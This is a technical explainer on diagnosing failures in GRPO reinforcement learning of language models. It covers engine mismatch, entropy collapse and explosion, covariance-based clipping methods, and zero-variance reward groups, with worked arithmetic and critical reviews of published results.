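One known bug to rule out affects attention on A100 GPUs in vLLM versions before 0.11.0, according to Unsloth.

A control run with matched engines is the clearest test of whether the mismatch caused the decline. Two runs start from a checkpoint saved before the decline, with the same prompts, reward, learning rate and optimizer state. One uses the original sampler, and the other uses a sampler that matches the trainer, such as VeXact. vLLM's *No More Train-Inference Mismatch* describes another option, which uses identical forward computations in vLLM and the TorchTitan training library. An easier approximation is to set `enforce_eager=True` in vLLM and leave the trainer uncompiled, which was enough to prevent collapse in the 1.5B experiment.

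| Original engines | Matched engines | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|
| Fails | Stable | Mismatch caused the failure |
| Fails | Fails at about the same step | Bad reward, learning rate or another shared setting |
| Fails | Fails much later | Mismatch made another problem worse |
| Stable | Stable | The first failure may have been chance; repeat with other seeds |

With the approximation, a second failure is weaker evidence against mismatch, because a small gap between the sampling engine and the trainer remains. Two or three seeds per condition are better than one, since the two samplers will produce different responses even from the same seed. The training reward is also a useful clue, because it fell in the mismatch runs of Zhong and colleagues but usually keeps rising when a policy exploits a faulty reward.

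Lowering the learning rate is a less useful control. It can rescue a run whether the engines were mismatched or the updates were too large, so a recovery doesn't show which problem the run had.

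## Entropy collapse and entropy explosion

A policy learns by comparing its own attempts, so training slows down when the attempts become too alike. Entropy collapse is a fall in entropy towards zero that happens early enough to stop exploration and further learning. Entropy explosion is the opposite failure, in which the policy's choices become so random that its text turns into noise.

Each position in a response has its own entropy. If the policy gives each possible next token $a$ the probability $p_a$, the entropy is

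$$H = -\sum_a p_a \log p_a.$$

If three tokens have probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the entropy at that position is 0.80 nats. The logged value is an average over all positions in the batch, and a few positions can account for most of it. A run with a logged entropy of 0.07 nats may have 1.4 nats at one position in twenty and almost none at the others, so a small average doesn't mean that the policy is nearly deterministic at every position.

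For a search agent, the average entropy should include only tokens the policy wrote. Otherwise, retrieved passages would change the entropy curve whenever the agent searches more or less often.

### Sharpening, collapse, lost variety and noise

Some drop in entropy is normal, because a policy that has learned which step comes next should be more certain of it. Samples on held-out problems show whether the drop is harmful. The most useful extra measure is pass@k, the share of problems that at least one of $k$ samples solves.

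| Change | Entropy | Accuracy of single samples | Pass@k |
|---|---|---|---|
| Useful sharpening | Falls | Rises | Holds or rises |
| Entropy collapse | Falls towards zero early | Stalls below what the task allows | Stalls or falls |
| Less variety between whole answers | Can move either way | May still rise | Falls |
| Entropy explosion | Rises quickly | Falls | Falls, and the text becomes incoherent |

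Suppose a policy solves each of two problems half the time. Its accuracy is 50% and its pass@8 is 99.6%. If RL makes it always solve the first problem and never the second, accuracy stays at 50%, but pass@8 drops to 50%. All rollouts for a given problem now get the same reward, so GRPO can learn nothing more from either problem.

Token entropy is a poor measure of variety between whole answers. A policy might choose between two solution methods with even odds at a single token, then write 500 more tokens with no uncertainty. Its entropy would average only 0.0014 nats per token, even though its answers are split evenly between the two methods. Another policy might reword every sentence but always use the same method. Counting the distinct final answers or methods for each prompt would distinguish these two policies.

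*Escaping Policy Contraction* measures this loss of variety in RLHF with a support retention ratio, the share of the SFT model's responses that still have non-negligible probability under the trained policy. Its method, CaPPO, combines the gradients for reward, entropy and KL, and steers token entropy towards a target. On four models of 7 to 14 billion parameters, CaPPO raised the ratio by 0.2 to 0.3 and the win rate by 2 to 4 points compared with PPO. The ratio needs a quality check alongside it, because it also falls when a policy stops writing bad responses.

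### Why entropy usually falls

The direction of the change depends on which tokens training reinforces. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, derive this for a softmax policy, i.e. one that turns a logit $z_a$ for each token into a probability. If an update changes the logits by small amounts $\Delta z_a$, the probabilities change by

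$$\Delta p_a \approx p_a\Big(\Delta z_a - \sum_b p_b\,\Delta z_b\Big).$$

These changes sum to zero, so the first-order change in entropy is

$$\Delta H \approx -\sum_a \Delta p_a \log p_a = -\,\text{Cov}(\log p,\ \Delta z),$$

where the covariance weights each token by its probability. Natural policy gradient is a variant that measures the size of an update by how much it changes the probabilities. It changes each logit by the learning rate $\eta$ times the token's advantage, which gives

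$$\Delta H \approx -\,\eta\,\text{Cov}(\log p,\ A).$$

Entropy falls when likely tokens tend to have high advantages and unlikely ones low advantages.

Take the probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 again, and give a reward of 1 to the first token only. The average reward is 0.7, so the advantages are 0.3, −0.7 and −0.7. The log-probabilities differ from their average by 0.445, −0.808 and −1.501. The covariance is

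$$0.7(0.445)(0.3) + 0.2(-0.808)(-0.7) + 0.1(-1.501)(-0.7) = +0.31.$$

| Token that earns the reward | Covariance | Predicted entropy change, $\eta = 0.1$ | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|
| First (0.7) | +0.31 | −0.031 | −0.032 |
| Second (0.2) | −0.16 | +0.016 | +0.016 |
| Third (0.1) | −0.15 | +0.015 | +0.015 |

When only one token earns a reward, the covariance is $p_a(\log p_a + H)$. Rewarding that token therefore lowers entropy if its probability is above $e^{-H}$ (0.45 here) and raises entropy if it is below.

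Ordinary policy gradient instead changes each logit by $\eta\,p_a A_a$, so the covariances for the first and third tokens become +0.10 and −0.03. The signs stay the same, but rewarding the rare token now raises entropy only about a third as much as rewarding the common one lowers it, because the policy samples the rare token less often.

In practice, the covariance is usually positive because the starting model's confident choices are more often right. Cui and colleagues checked this on Qwen2.5-7B with one update per batch, treating each whole response as a single action. The covariance stayed positive throughout, and its curve closely resembled that of the rate of entropy loss. It was larger on easy prompts, so a run with many easy prompts should lose entropy faster.

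The derivation treats the logits at each position as independent parameters, although in a real network they share weights.

### A curve that relates entropy to score

Cui and colleagues also trained 11 base models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters on mathematics and code, without an entropy bonus or a KL penalty. Averaged over 2,400 gradient steps, 73% of the fall in entropy and 76% of the gain in score came in the first 200. They fitted the score $R$ with

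$$R = -a\,e^{H} + b.$$

This gives a ceiling of $b - a$ at zero entropy. If $a$ is 20 points and $b$ is 65, the ceiling is 45 points. The score is 32.0 at an entropy of 0.5 nats and 42.9 at 0.1 nats, so reducing entropy from 0.1 nats to zero can add only 2.1 more points.

For Qwen2.5 models, they fitted the curve to the first 36 training steps and predicted the next 200. The average error was 0.9 percentage points on mathematics and 1.2 on code. In a small run, the same fit could give an early estimate of whether more steps are worth the compute.

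The fit doesn't show that losing entropy causes the gain. Entropy and score both change quickly at first and then level off, so many smooth formulas would fit the relationship well. The formula also doesn't reliably predict the effects of interventions. On the fitted curve, higher entropy goes with a lower score, but one of Cui and colleagues' methods kept entropy more than ten times as high as plain GRPO did and scored better. Cui and colleagues present the curve as a description of runs without entropy control, and note that experiments with other starting models or with off-policy data had different entropy patterns.

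### Clipping and DAPO's raised upper limit

*DAPO* raised the upper clipping limit from the usual 20% to 28% and left the lower one at 20%, a change known as clip-higher.

The upper limit mainly affects unlikely tokens. A token with probability 0.9 can never reach it, because its probability would have to exceed 1. A token with probability 0.01 reaches it at 0.012 under the usual setting and at 0.0128 under *DAPO*'s. The higher limit lets a rare but successful token become likely faster. If every batch moved the token exactly to the limit, its probability would rise from 0.01 to 0.5 in 22 batches under the usual setting and 16 under *DAPO*'s.

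*Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy* (2025) analyses both clipping limits. The upper limit lowers entropy by blocking updates that would make unlikely tokens more likely, while the lower limit raises entropy by blocking updates that would make them even less likely. With the standard settings, the upper limit has the stronger effect.

The clearest test used random rewards. These are unrelated to a token's probability, so the expected covariance is zero and the covariance result alone predicts no systematic change in entropy. Entropy still fell, which suggests that clipping was the cause. Besides raising the upper clipping limit, tightening the lower one should help keep entropy up, because clipping then sooner removes the gradient that makes unlikely tokens even less likely.

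### Which explanations are compatible

Four further explanations fit with the covariance result, although they suggest different fixes.

| Proposed cause | Relation to the covariance result |
|---|---|
| Clipping limits | Clipping changes which updates remain, so it adds an effect of its own |
| Several updates per batch | More updates move importance ratios further from 1, so clipping has more influence |
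| Positive advantages | Sampled tokens are mostly likely ones, so rewarding them usually gives a positive covariance |
| Numerical precision | A mismatch between engines can clip a token before any update |

*Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) identifies the clipping limits, the number of off-policy updates and the diversity of the training data as factors that affect entropy. The first two are closely linked, because clipping has no effect when there is only one update per batch and the training and inference engines match. In that case, only the advantages determine how entropy changes. Clipping matters much more with eight updates per batch, which Cui and colleagues used in their main comparison.

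*Addressing Performance Saturation for LLM RL via Precise Entropy Curve Control* (2026) concludes that collapse becomes the default once positive advantages dominate training. This explanation depends on which tokens the policy usually samples, because a positive advantage on a rare token raises entropy, as in the three-token example.

The effect of precision on entropy is plausible but less certain. A precision mismatch between engines distorts the importance ratios of unlikely tokens most, so false clipping at the upper limit should mainly keep those tokens from becoming more likely and lower entropy. Comparing entropy curves from runs with matched and mismatched engines would test this.

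### Clip-Cov and KL-Cov

Cui and colleagues used the covariance to decide which tokens to restrict. For each token $i$ in the batch, they compute

$$c_i = \big(\log \pi_\theta(i) - \overline{\log \pi_\theta}\big)\big(A_i - \bar{A}\big),$$

where the bars are averages over all tokens in the batch. The average of $c_i$ is the batch's covariance between log-probability and advantage.

Clip-Cov randomly selects 0.02% of all tokens in the batch, choosing only from those whose $c_i$ lies between 1 and 5, and removes their gradients. KL-Cov instead penalizes the tokens with the highest $c_i$ for moving away from the policy that sampled the batch. It used a coefficient of 1 and penalized the top 0.2% of tokens for the 7B model and the top 0.02% for the 32B model. In a batch of 2,048 responses with 1,000 tokens each, Clip-Cov would remove the gradients of about 410 tokens, and KL-Cov at 0.2% would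 penalize about 4,100.

A small fraction of tokens can change the entropy curve because most of the covariance cancels out. At the first step with Qwen2.5-7B, $c_i$ averaged 0.003 over all tokens but 3.1 over the top 0.2%. These tokens contributed $0.002 \times 3.1 = 0.006$ to the average, twice the overall average of 0.003. The sum of $c_i$ over the remaining tokens was therefore negative, which corresponds to rising entropy.

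Verma describes Clip-Cov as acting on already confident choices that training is reinforcing, but at typical entropies such tokens rarely reach the lower bound of 1 on $c_i$. A log-probability cannot exceed 0, so a token's log-probability can exceed the batch average by at most about the average entropy. The model in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* had an entropy of 0.37 nats before training. The largest possible advantage in a group of eight is 2.65, so $c_i$ is at most about $0.37 \times 2.65 = 0.98$ for a token that training reinforces.

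An unlikely token in a wrong answer easily reaches the bound: with a probability of 0.007 and an advantage of −1, its $c_i$ is about 4.6. Clip-Cov therefore seems to work mainly by preventing updates that would further lower the probability of unlikely tokens in wrong answers, much like a tighter lower clipping limit. To test whether the choice of tokens matters, the same 2025 work includes a control called Rand-Pos-Clip, which removes the gradients of an equal share of tokens, chosen at random from those with positive advantages. If the covariance identifies the right tokens, Clip-Cov should beat this control.

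The formula can also be wrong for individual tokens, because it compares tokens across the whole batch, while the theory compares alternatives at one position. Suppose one token has a probability of 0.4 and twelve others have 0.05 each. Rewarding the first token lowers entropy, since 0.4 is far above $e^{-H} = 0.11$. But its log-probability is −0.92, below a batch average of −0.37, so the formula gives it a negative $c_i$, as if rewarding it raised entropy. *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025) similarly criticizes the estimate for treating different contexts as equivalent.

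### Results on Qwen2.5-7B

Cui and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on *DAPO*'s mathematics problems with eight rollouts per prompt. The scores are percentages, and those for AIME and AMC are averages over 32 samples per problem.

| Benchmark | GRPO | Clip-higher | Clip-Cov | KL-Cov |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 21.2 | 18.1 | 22.1 | 22.6 |
| AIME 2025 | 9.6 | 11.5 | 15.8 | 12.9 |
| AMC | 58.7 | 56.6 | 58.2 | 61.4 |
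| MATH-500 | 78.8 | 79.2 | 80.4 | 80.8 |
| OMNI-MATH | 27.9 | 29.8 | 30.5 | 29.1 |
| OlympiadBench | 40.7 | 43.3 | 44.1 | 42.6 |
| Minerva | 36.7 | 40.4 | 41.1 | 38.2 |
| Average as published | 38.6 | 38.8 | 40.4 | 40.6 |
| Plain average of the seven scores | 39.1 | 39.8 | 41.7 | 41.1 |

The published averages differ from the plain averages of the seven scores, and switching between them changes which method comes first. KL-Cov gains 2.0 points over GRPO with either average. Clip-Cov gains 1.8 points with the published averages and 2.7 with the plain ones.

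Both methods look better than GRPO, but the evidence for ranking them is weak. AIME 2025 has 30 problems, so Clip-Cov's 6.2-point lead there amounts to fewer than two extra problems solved per attempt. The comparison also omits variation between training seeds. The published gains on Qwen2.5-32B were larger (4.5 points for Clip-Cov and 6.4 for KL-Cov), so small models may benefit less.

Clip-higher raised entropy and scores early in training, but training later became unstable, and scores levelled off and declined. Of the two covariance methods, KL-Cov had the steadier entropy curve, so it is the better one to try first. verl's *Recipe* (2025) includes a script that trains the 7B model with KL-Cov on a single machine.

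### Why entropy bonuses overshoot

An entropy bonus adds $\alpha H$ to the objective, which rewards the policy for staying uncertain. Cui and colleagues tried four values of $\alpha$. At 0.0001 and 0.001, the bonus had little effect, and at 0.01, entropy exploded. At 0.005, entropy was stable, but the score was no better than in the other runs.

The size of the vocabulary helps to explain this sensitivity. Consider a single choice among 150,000 tokens, of which one earns a reward of 1 and the rest earn 0. The policy that maximizes reward plus $\alpha H$ picks the right token with probability

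$$\frac{e^{1/\alpha}}{e^{1/\alpha} + 149{,}999}.$$

With $\alpha = 0.05$, the policy writes the correct token 99.97% of the time. With $\alpha = 0.1$, it does so only 13% of the time and otherwise writes a random token. Each wrong token is unlikely, but there are so many that together they hold most of the probability. The example shows that doubling $\alpha$ can turn reliable text into noise, but these values don't carry over to a real run, where the reward scale and the averaging differ.

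The coefficient can instead depend on the measured entropy. One of the baselines in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* adjusts the bonus to keep entropy above a threshold, which in one setting is the 0.37 nats measured before training. CaPPO's controller does something similar for PPO. An adaptive coefficient avoids the search for one fixed value for the whole run, but it still requires choosing a target entropy.

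Cui and colleagues found that a KL penalty towards the reference policy stabilized entropy but lowered the score. Raising the sampling temperature delays entropy collapse but does not prevent it, according to work cited in *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR*.

### Five runs of a search agent

Verma tried most of these methods on his search agent, which is based on Qwen3-4B.

| Run | Entropy control | Result |
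|---|---|---|
| v1 | None | Entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 nats in 250 steps |
| v2 | Large entropy bonus | Entropy exploded and the text became incoherent |
| v3 | Smaller entropy bonus | No stable level |
| v4 | Clip-higher | Entropy collapsed later than in v1 |
| v5 | Clip-Cov | Entropy was about 0.73 nats, then drifted down to about 0.64 by step 750 |

The series agrees with Cui and colleagues that entropy falls without control, that bonuses are hard to tune, and that clip-higher alone isn't enough for a long run. Verma goes further and argues that a fixed bonus has no stable setting, because the pressure on entropy changes during training. The run with $\alpha = 0.005$ is a counterexample, as is the PPO run with an entropy bonus in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I*, which stayed stable with the right settings. Verma's evidence on v3 is also inconsistent, because he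 reports a return of the pressure towards collapse in one table and a slower explosion in another.

Verma describes the entropy of v5 as a damped oscillation. The plot of all five runs can't confirm this because, according to its caption, only the end points of each run and the peak of v2 are logged values, and the shape between them is interpolated.

It is also unclear how much of the result comes from Clip-Cov. v5 kept *DAPO*'s upper limit of 28%, and Verma's appendix lists v5 with the correctness gate (his revised reward) but v4 with clip-higher alone. In a separate run without Clip-Cov, entropy stayed high while accuracy fluctuated, which suggests that other parts of the recipe can keep entropy high and that high entropy alone did not produce steady learning. Each setting apparently had one run, so chance may also explain some of the differences.

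Entropy in v5 was 0.73 nats, almost four times as high as at the start of v1, which also needs an explanation. If v5 started from a similar value to v1, Clip-Cov raised the policy's entropy above its initial level. A log that includes the first steps of both runs would show when the rise happened.

From step 500 to step 750 of v5, accuracy rose by 8.4 points on NQ and 5.6 on TriviaQA while entropy slowly fell. Verma takes this as a sign that some reduction in entropy is useful. But with about 36 questions per dataset, the gains amount to three more correct answers on NQ and two on TriviaQA, so they could easily be noise.

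The book's Clip-Cov formula is also worth checking before use. The comment in Verma's code describes multiplying the advantage by the centred probability, while Cui and colleagues use the log-probability. Probabilities of 0.01 and 0.0001 differ by only 0.0099, but their logarithms differ by 4.6. With plain probabilities, very rare tokens would hardly stand out from unlikely ones, and bounds of 1 and 5 would select a different set of tokens. The comment also describes Clip-Cov as removing the tokens at the top of the ranking, whereas the original method picks tokens at random between the bounds. Since this is only a comment, the verl implementation used in his runs may have been correct.

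### Does higher entropy mean better learning?

The case for higher entropy rests mainly on experiments where a method raised both entropy and the score. These methods also change which tokens training reinforces, so the higher entropy may not be what improved the score. Cui and colleagues themselves found no relationship between the entropy level they set and performance.

*Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) compared several methods on 3B and 7B models and found no consistent link either. Under GTPO, entropy fell close to zero early in training, but the final 3B and 7B models still solved 61.0% and 71.0% of MATH500, respectively, with greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token. Low entropy therefore didn't prevent useful learning. However, *DAPO* reached 77.2% at 7B, so early collapse may still have hurt accuracy.

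The ranking also depends on the metric. At 7B, *DAPO* had the best greedy accuracy on MATH500, but its pass@64 was 92.6%, compared with 94.0% for KL-Cov and 94.8% for EP-GRPO. Averaged over five benchmarks, Clip-Cov scored highest at 3B and KL-Cov scored highest at 7B. None of these rankings followed the order of the entropy curves.

Clip-Cov failed severely in the 7B run of the same experiments. MATH500 accuracy fell from 60.8% at step 3,600 to 0.2% at step 4,000 and never recovered. Responses grew until they hit the token limit, and the share with a final answer in the required box fell from 95.2% to 1.0%. In most updates during this period, rewards did not differ within groups and Clip-Cov had no tokens to act on. Clip-Cov only removes gradients, so it could not help when the policy had almost no gradient left.

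Too much entropy can also limit a run's performance before the text becomes incoherent. *Quantile Advantage Estimation* (2025) found that clip-higher prevented collapse but performance still stalled later. Between steps 80 and 200, varied words such as "wait" and "perhaps" gave way to rigid templates built on words such as "so" and "let". The authors interpret this as a sign of entropy explosion. It also illustrates why average entropy is a weak measure of exploration, since the reasoning became more uniform even though entropy had not collapsed.

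*SCOPE-RL* (2025) offers a way to reconcile these results. Its method keeps entropy within a chosen range, so different levels could be compared. Escaping collapse improved performance, but raising entropy beyond an optimal level made it worse. If there is such an optimum, raising entropy helps a policy below it and hurts one above it. The optimum may well differ between tasks and models, so there is little reason to copy 0.64 nats from a search agent to a mathematics run.

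Where entropy occurs probably matters as much as its average. *Reasoning with Exploration* (2025) adds an entropy term to the advantage, which strengthens learning at uncertain positions. Responses kept getting longer beyond 1,000 steps, and the policy did better on the tests than one trained with an ordinary entropy bonus. The policy gradually became more confident at the uncertain positions, so the benefit did not come from keeping entropy high there. *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* warns that strengthening learning on high-entropy tokens also magnifies changes in entropy, making it harder to control.

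*Addressing Performance Saturation for LLM RL via Precise Entropy Curve Control* argues that a run can improve its reward without losing entropy if the algorithm selects which advantages contribute to the gradient. The three-token example shows why this is possible. Rewarding a correct answer raises the expected reward whether its probability starts at 0.7 or 0.1, but entropy falls in the first case and rises in the second.

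| Method | Effect on entropy | Effect on score |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy bonus of 0.005 (Cui and colleagues) | Stable | No better than the other runs |
| KL penalty to the reference (Cui and colleagues) | Stable | Lower |
| Clip-higher on 7B (Cui and colleagues) | Higher, later unstable | 0.2 points above GRPO as published |
| KL-Cov on 7B (Cui and colleagues) | Over ten times GRPO's level late in training | 2.0 points above GRPO |
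| CaPPO (*Escaping Policy Contraction*) | Steered towards a target | Win rate 2 to 4 points above PPO |
| GTPO on 7B (*Not All Entropy Is Equal*) | Close to zero early | 6.2 points below *DAPO* on MATH500 |

When entropy falls, the next step is to sample 16 responses to each of about 200 held-out problems at an early and a late checkpoint, and compare accuracy and pass@8. If both are rising, the run needs no entropy fix. If accuracy is rising but pass@8 is falling, the sharper policy may still be better for a model that will answer each question once, but a run meant to continue for thousands of steps needs varied responses.

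If both have stalled, the first options to try are using fewer updates per batch or raising the upper clipping limit to 28%, since either takes only a change of settings. KL-Cov is a reasonable next step, starting with the fraction published for the model's size. *HEALing Entropy Collapse* (2026) used the smaller fraction, 0.02%, also with a coefficient of 1. Each change should start from the same checkpoint, saved before entropy reached its floor, because a policy can't learn that an alternative works once it has stopped sampling that alternative.

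## Prompt groups that give no learning signal

GRPO learns from a prompt only if some of its rollouts score better than others. In a zero-variance group, all rollouts get the same reward, so the advantage formula divides zero by zero. *SCOPE-RL* follows the usual practice of setting these advantages to zero. Dr. GRPO drops the division, but the advantages are still zero because every reward equals the group mean.

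A single success makes a group much more useful. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, show that if $k$ of $g$ rollouts earn a reward of 1 and the rest earn 0, the update from that prompt is

$$\frac{\sqrt{k(g-k)}}{g}\,\big(\bar{s}_+ - \bar{s}_-\big),$$

where $\bar{s}_+$ and $\bar{s}_-$ are the average gradients of the log-probability of correct and wrong responses. The first factor is the group's standard deviation. With eight rollouts, it is 0.50 for four successes, 0.33 for one and 0 for none.

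### How often groups agree

If the policy solves a prompt with probability $p$, all $g$ rollouts agree with probability

$$p^g + (1-p)^g.$$

| Success probability | 8 rollouts | 16 rollouts | 64 rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.8% | 0.003% | almost 0 |
| 0.9 | 43% | 19% | 0.1% |
| 0.05 | 66% | 44% | 4% |
| 0.01 | 92% | 85% | 53% |
| Big-Math problems, Llama 3.1 8B | 44% | 32% | 17% |

For the last row, Bay and Yearick applied the formula to 215,608 problems, using Llama's success rate over 64 attempts at each. They conclude that 11.2% of the problems can never give a signal, because the model solved them either every time or never. That figure is probably too high, since a problem with a true success rate of 1% has a 53% chance of failing all 64 attempts.

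The formula uses each prompt's success rate, not the average over all prompts. With 50% average accuracy and groups of eight responses, 0.8% of groups are all correct or all wrong if the policy solves every prompt half the time. If it always solves half the prompts and never solves the rest, every group is all correct or all wrong.

### Is this the same failure as entropy collapse?

Entropy collapse can produce zero-variance groups by pushing each prompt's success rate towards 0 or 1. A high-entropy policy also produces them when a problem is so hard that every rollout fails or so easy that every rollout succeeds. A broken answer parser gives every rollout a zero, however varied the responses are.

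The responses in the zero-variance groups usually show which case applies. Useful metrics to log for each group are the number of different final answers, the share of responses with no extracted answer, and the similarity of the response texts.

| What the group contains | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| All wrong, with nearly identical texts and the same answer | Entropy collapse |
| All wrong, with several different answers | Task too hard |
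| All wrong, with the same answer but different reasoning | A consistent misconception |
| No extracted answers, or answers that a person would accept | Faulty parser, wrong format or a low length cap |
| All correct, with varied texts | Task too easy |
| All correct, with nearly identical texts | A sharpened policy; check pass@8 on held-out problems |

When a run's reward stays at zero, Verma first checks the group variance, the answer extractor and the format reward. The answer extractor is the easiest of the three to rule out.

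A growing share of zero-variance groups can also indicate progress. In a simulation by Bay and Yearick, the share rose towards 100% as the policy mastered its prompts. It therefore helps to plot all-correct and all-wrong groups separately.

### Too much fine-tuning before GRPO

*SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (Aphale and Liu, 2026) makes the strongest case for linking the two failures. Aphale and Liu fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-3B on 5,000 coding problems and saved five checkpoints. They then ran 400 steps of GRPO from each checkpoint, with eight rollouts per prompt and no KL penalty, and averaged the results over three seeds.

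| Epochs of fine-tuning | Entropy before GRPO | Pass@1 before GRPO | Highest pass@10 during GRPO | Pass@10 after GRPO, 128 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.227 nats | 15.1% | 80.6% | 59.7% |
| 1.9 | 0.163 nats | 16.3% | 75.0% | 64.3% |
| 2.9 | 0.156 nats | 15.9% | 67.1% | 59.4% |
| 3.8 | 0.171 nats | 17.3% | 60.8% | 56.6% |
| 5.8 | 0.120 nats | 18.7% | 48.1% | 55.3% |

The checkpoint with the best pass@1 before GRPO gave the worst result afterwards, so choosing a starting point by fine-tuning score would have been a mistake. The size of the effect is less certain, because the gap between the first and last checkpoints is 32.5 points in the evaluations during training but 4.4 points in the final one. In the final evaluation, all five policies had a lower pass@10 than before GRPO.

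GRPO widened the entropy gap. Entropy in the run from the 1.0-epoch checkpoint was 4.3 times that in the run from the 5.8-epoch checkpoint at step 10, and 12.3 times at step 400. These figures use the lowest value among five test prompts, measured only at the start of the response, so they may partly reflect how firmly the model had learned the opening of the required format.

Aphale and Liu argue that low entropy made the rollouts alike, which removed the learning signal and caused further collapse. In one seed of the 5.8-epoch run, pass@1 fell to 8.5% at step 50 and 2.0% at step 200. At a pass@1 of 2.0%, the formula predicts that all rollouts get the same reward in 85% of groups. They calculated this figure from evaluation problems rather than logging it during training.

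Several of their results don't fit this explanation well:

- Pass@1 had already fallen by more than half at step 50. The formula gives only 19% zero-variance groups at the start, although the true share would be higher if success rates varied between problems. Such groups can stall a policy, but they do not push it towards worse answers.
- At step 200, pass@10 was 17.6%, close to the 18.3% expected if every problem had a 2% success rate. If the policy had repeated one answer per problem, pass@10 would have been about 2%.
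- Pass@10 later recovered to 33.1%, so the policy was still able to learn.
- Label smoothing, which trains the model to be less certain, raised the last checkpoint's pass@1 to 60.0% before GRPO. At that rate, under 2% of groups should agree if the problems are similarly hard, yet pass@10 during GRPO never exceeded 21.4%.

The zero-variance groups in this run therefore look more like a result of the falling success rate than its original cause. Aphale and Liu also trained DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, which started with a pass@1 of 35% to 41% and improved slightly from every starting checkpoint. This agrees with the formula, but the two models differ in more than their success rates.

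### The advantage collapse rate

*Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization* (He, Sun et al., 2026) defines the advantage collapse rate (ACR) as the share of groups in a batch whose rewards have a standard deviation below $10^{-6}$. If 26 of 64 groups fall below that threshold, the ACR is 0.41. The trainer already has the rewards, so logging the ACR takes almost no extra computation.

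They compared 245 set-ups that combined five model sizes, seven difficulty levels and seven group sizes. The average ACR over the first 100 steps explained 62% of the variation in final accuracy on MATH-500. The fitted line was

$$\text{accuracy (\%)} = 51.4 - 29.6 \times \text{ACR}.$$

An ACR of 0.2 thus corresponds to 45.5% and an ACR of 0.5 to 36.6%. However, larger models generally had both a lower ACR and higher accuracy, so the two would be correlated even if zero-variance groups did no harm. Raising the sampling temperature from 0.1 to 1.0 lowered the ACR from 0.46 to 0.08, but accuracy peaked at temperatures between 0.3 and 0.5. The ACR measures wasted rollouts well, but minimizing it is not a sensible goal.

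Comparing the ACR with the formula can also reveal errors. For their main runs, He and colleagues chose problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B solved 30% to 50% of the time, so at first between 1% and 6% of groups of eight should be all correct or all wrong. But the model's average ACR during training was 0.40, with 24.8% of groups all wrong and 15.2% all correct. Learning could explain the all-correct groups, but not so many all-wrong ones. Differences between the screening and training settings, or the 1,024-token length limit, might explain those.

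The ACR should be calculated from correctness alone. *Diversity-Enhanced Reasoning for Subjective Questions* (2025) combines a correctness reward with a diversity bonus. If every response in a group has the same correctness score, only the bonus varies, as with the search agent's grounding bonus. An ACR based on the total reward would count such a group as healthy.

### Comparing the fixes

| Fix | Evidence | Cost |
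|---|---|---|
| Resample until rewards differ | 7B: 68.3% on MATH-500, against 65.0% with GRPO (He and colleagues) | 1.8 times as many rollouts |
| Give partial credit | Fewer discarded groups in four robot tasks (*Prism-GRPO*) | Needs a reliable measure of progress, which the policy may learn to exploit |
| Filter prompts by difficulty | ACR of about 0.30 at medium difficulty, above 0.45 at the extremes (He and colleagues) | Extra rollouts before training; success rates change as the policy learns |
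| Use larger groups | 32% of groups agree with 16 rollouts, 44% with 8 (Bay and Yearick) | Twice the rollouts per prompt |
| Add a value model | 2B: 81% on AIME 2025, against 74% without one (MiniCPM RL Team) | Another network to store and train |

**Resampling.** *DAPO*'s dynamic sampling discards zero-variance groups and draws new prompts until the batch is full. If a share $u$ of groups has no variance, this takes about $1/(1-u)$ times as many rollouts, or 1.8 times at 44% and 3.3 times at 70%. The actual number can be higher. In *MR-IQA-2* (2026), which trains a model to judge image quality, 15.75% of GRPO's groups had no variance. Resampling used 1.87 times as many rollouts, rather than the 1.2 times given by the formula, and made each epoch 39.5% longer. The scores improved slightly, but the final version went back to GRPO because of the extra computation.

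Resampling also distorts the reward curve. If the policy always solves half the prompts and solves the rest half the time, its accuracy is 75%, but the groups that resampling keeps average 50%. The log should record rewards before resampling discards any groups.

**Partial credit.** If eight programs all fail but pass different numbers of unit tests, scoring them by the share of tests passed gives them different rewards. *Prism-GRPO* (2026) scores the quality of a robot's movements in a similar way, so it discarded fewer groups and kept rollouts closer to the minimum of 512 per step. Replacing these scores with random numbers, as its control condition does, also keeps almost every group in the batch, so a lower discard rate alone doesn't show that a new reward is useful.

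**Difficulty filtering.** Aphale and Liu sampled each problem 16 times and kept those with 1 to 14 successes. This takes as many samples as two training visits to each problem with groups of eight, so it is most useful when a run uses its prompts repeatedly. Problems with no successes are worth testing again later, because an improved policy may solve some of them. For most small runs with a working parser, difficulty filtering is the best fix to try first.

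**Larger groups.** On the Big-Math problems, 1,000 rollouts give about 70 groups with mixed rewards when the group size is eight, and about 43 when it is 16. Larger groups waste fewer rollouts but cover fewer prompts, so they are most useful when nearly all the available prompts are hard.

He and colleagues propose an alternative that needs less compute, which adds artificial rewards when calculating a group's mean and standard deviation. Adding one artificial reward of 0.1 to a group of eight wrong answers gives each answer an advantage of −0.35, and adding one of 0.5 to a group of eight correct answers gives each an advantage of +0.35. With the full method, which varies the number of artificial rewards, the 7B model reached 74.1% on MATH-500 without extra rollouts.

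That gain needs replication because the GRPO baseline had problems. All six models scored lower on grade-school maths after GRPO than before it, and Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B fell from 80.2% to 49.8%. The untrained models could use the better of two prompts, which may explain some of the drop. Artificial rewards also can't show which answer in a group is better. They push all eight answers in the same direction, which in all-correct groups reinforces what the policy already does. *Save Your Saturated Data* (2026) adds zeros to all-correct groups and warns that larger advantages don't lead to better performance.

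### A value model in JustRL II

A value model can give a signal even when all rollouts fail. If its predicted reward falls from 0.30 to 0.05 at a faulty step, the tokens in that step get a negative advantage without comparison to other rollouts. If the value model correctly predicts zero from the start, the prompt still gives no signal.

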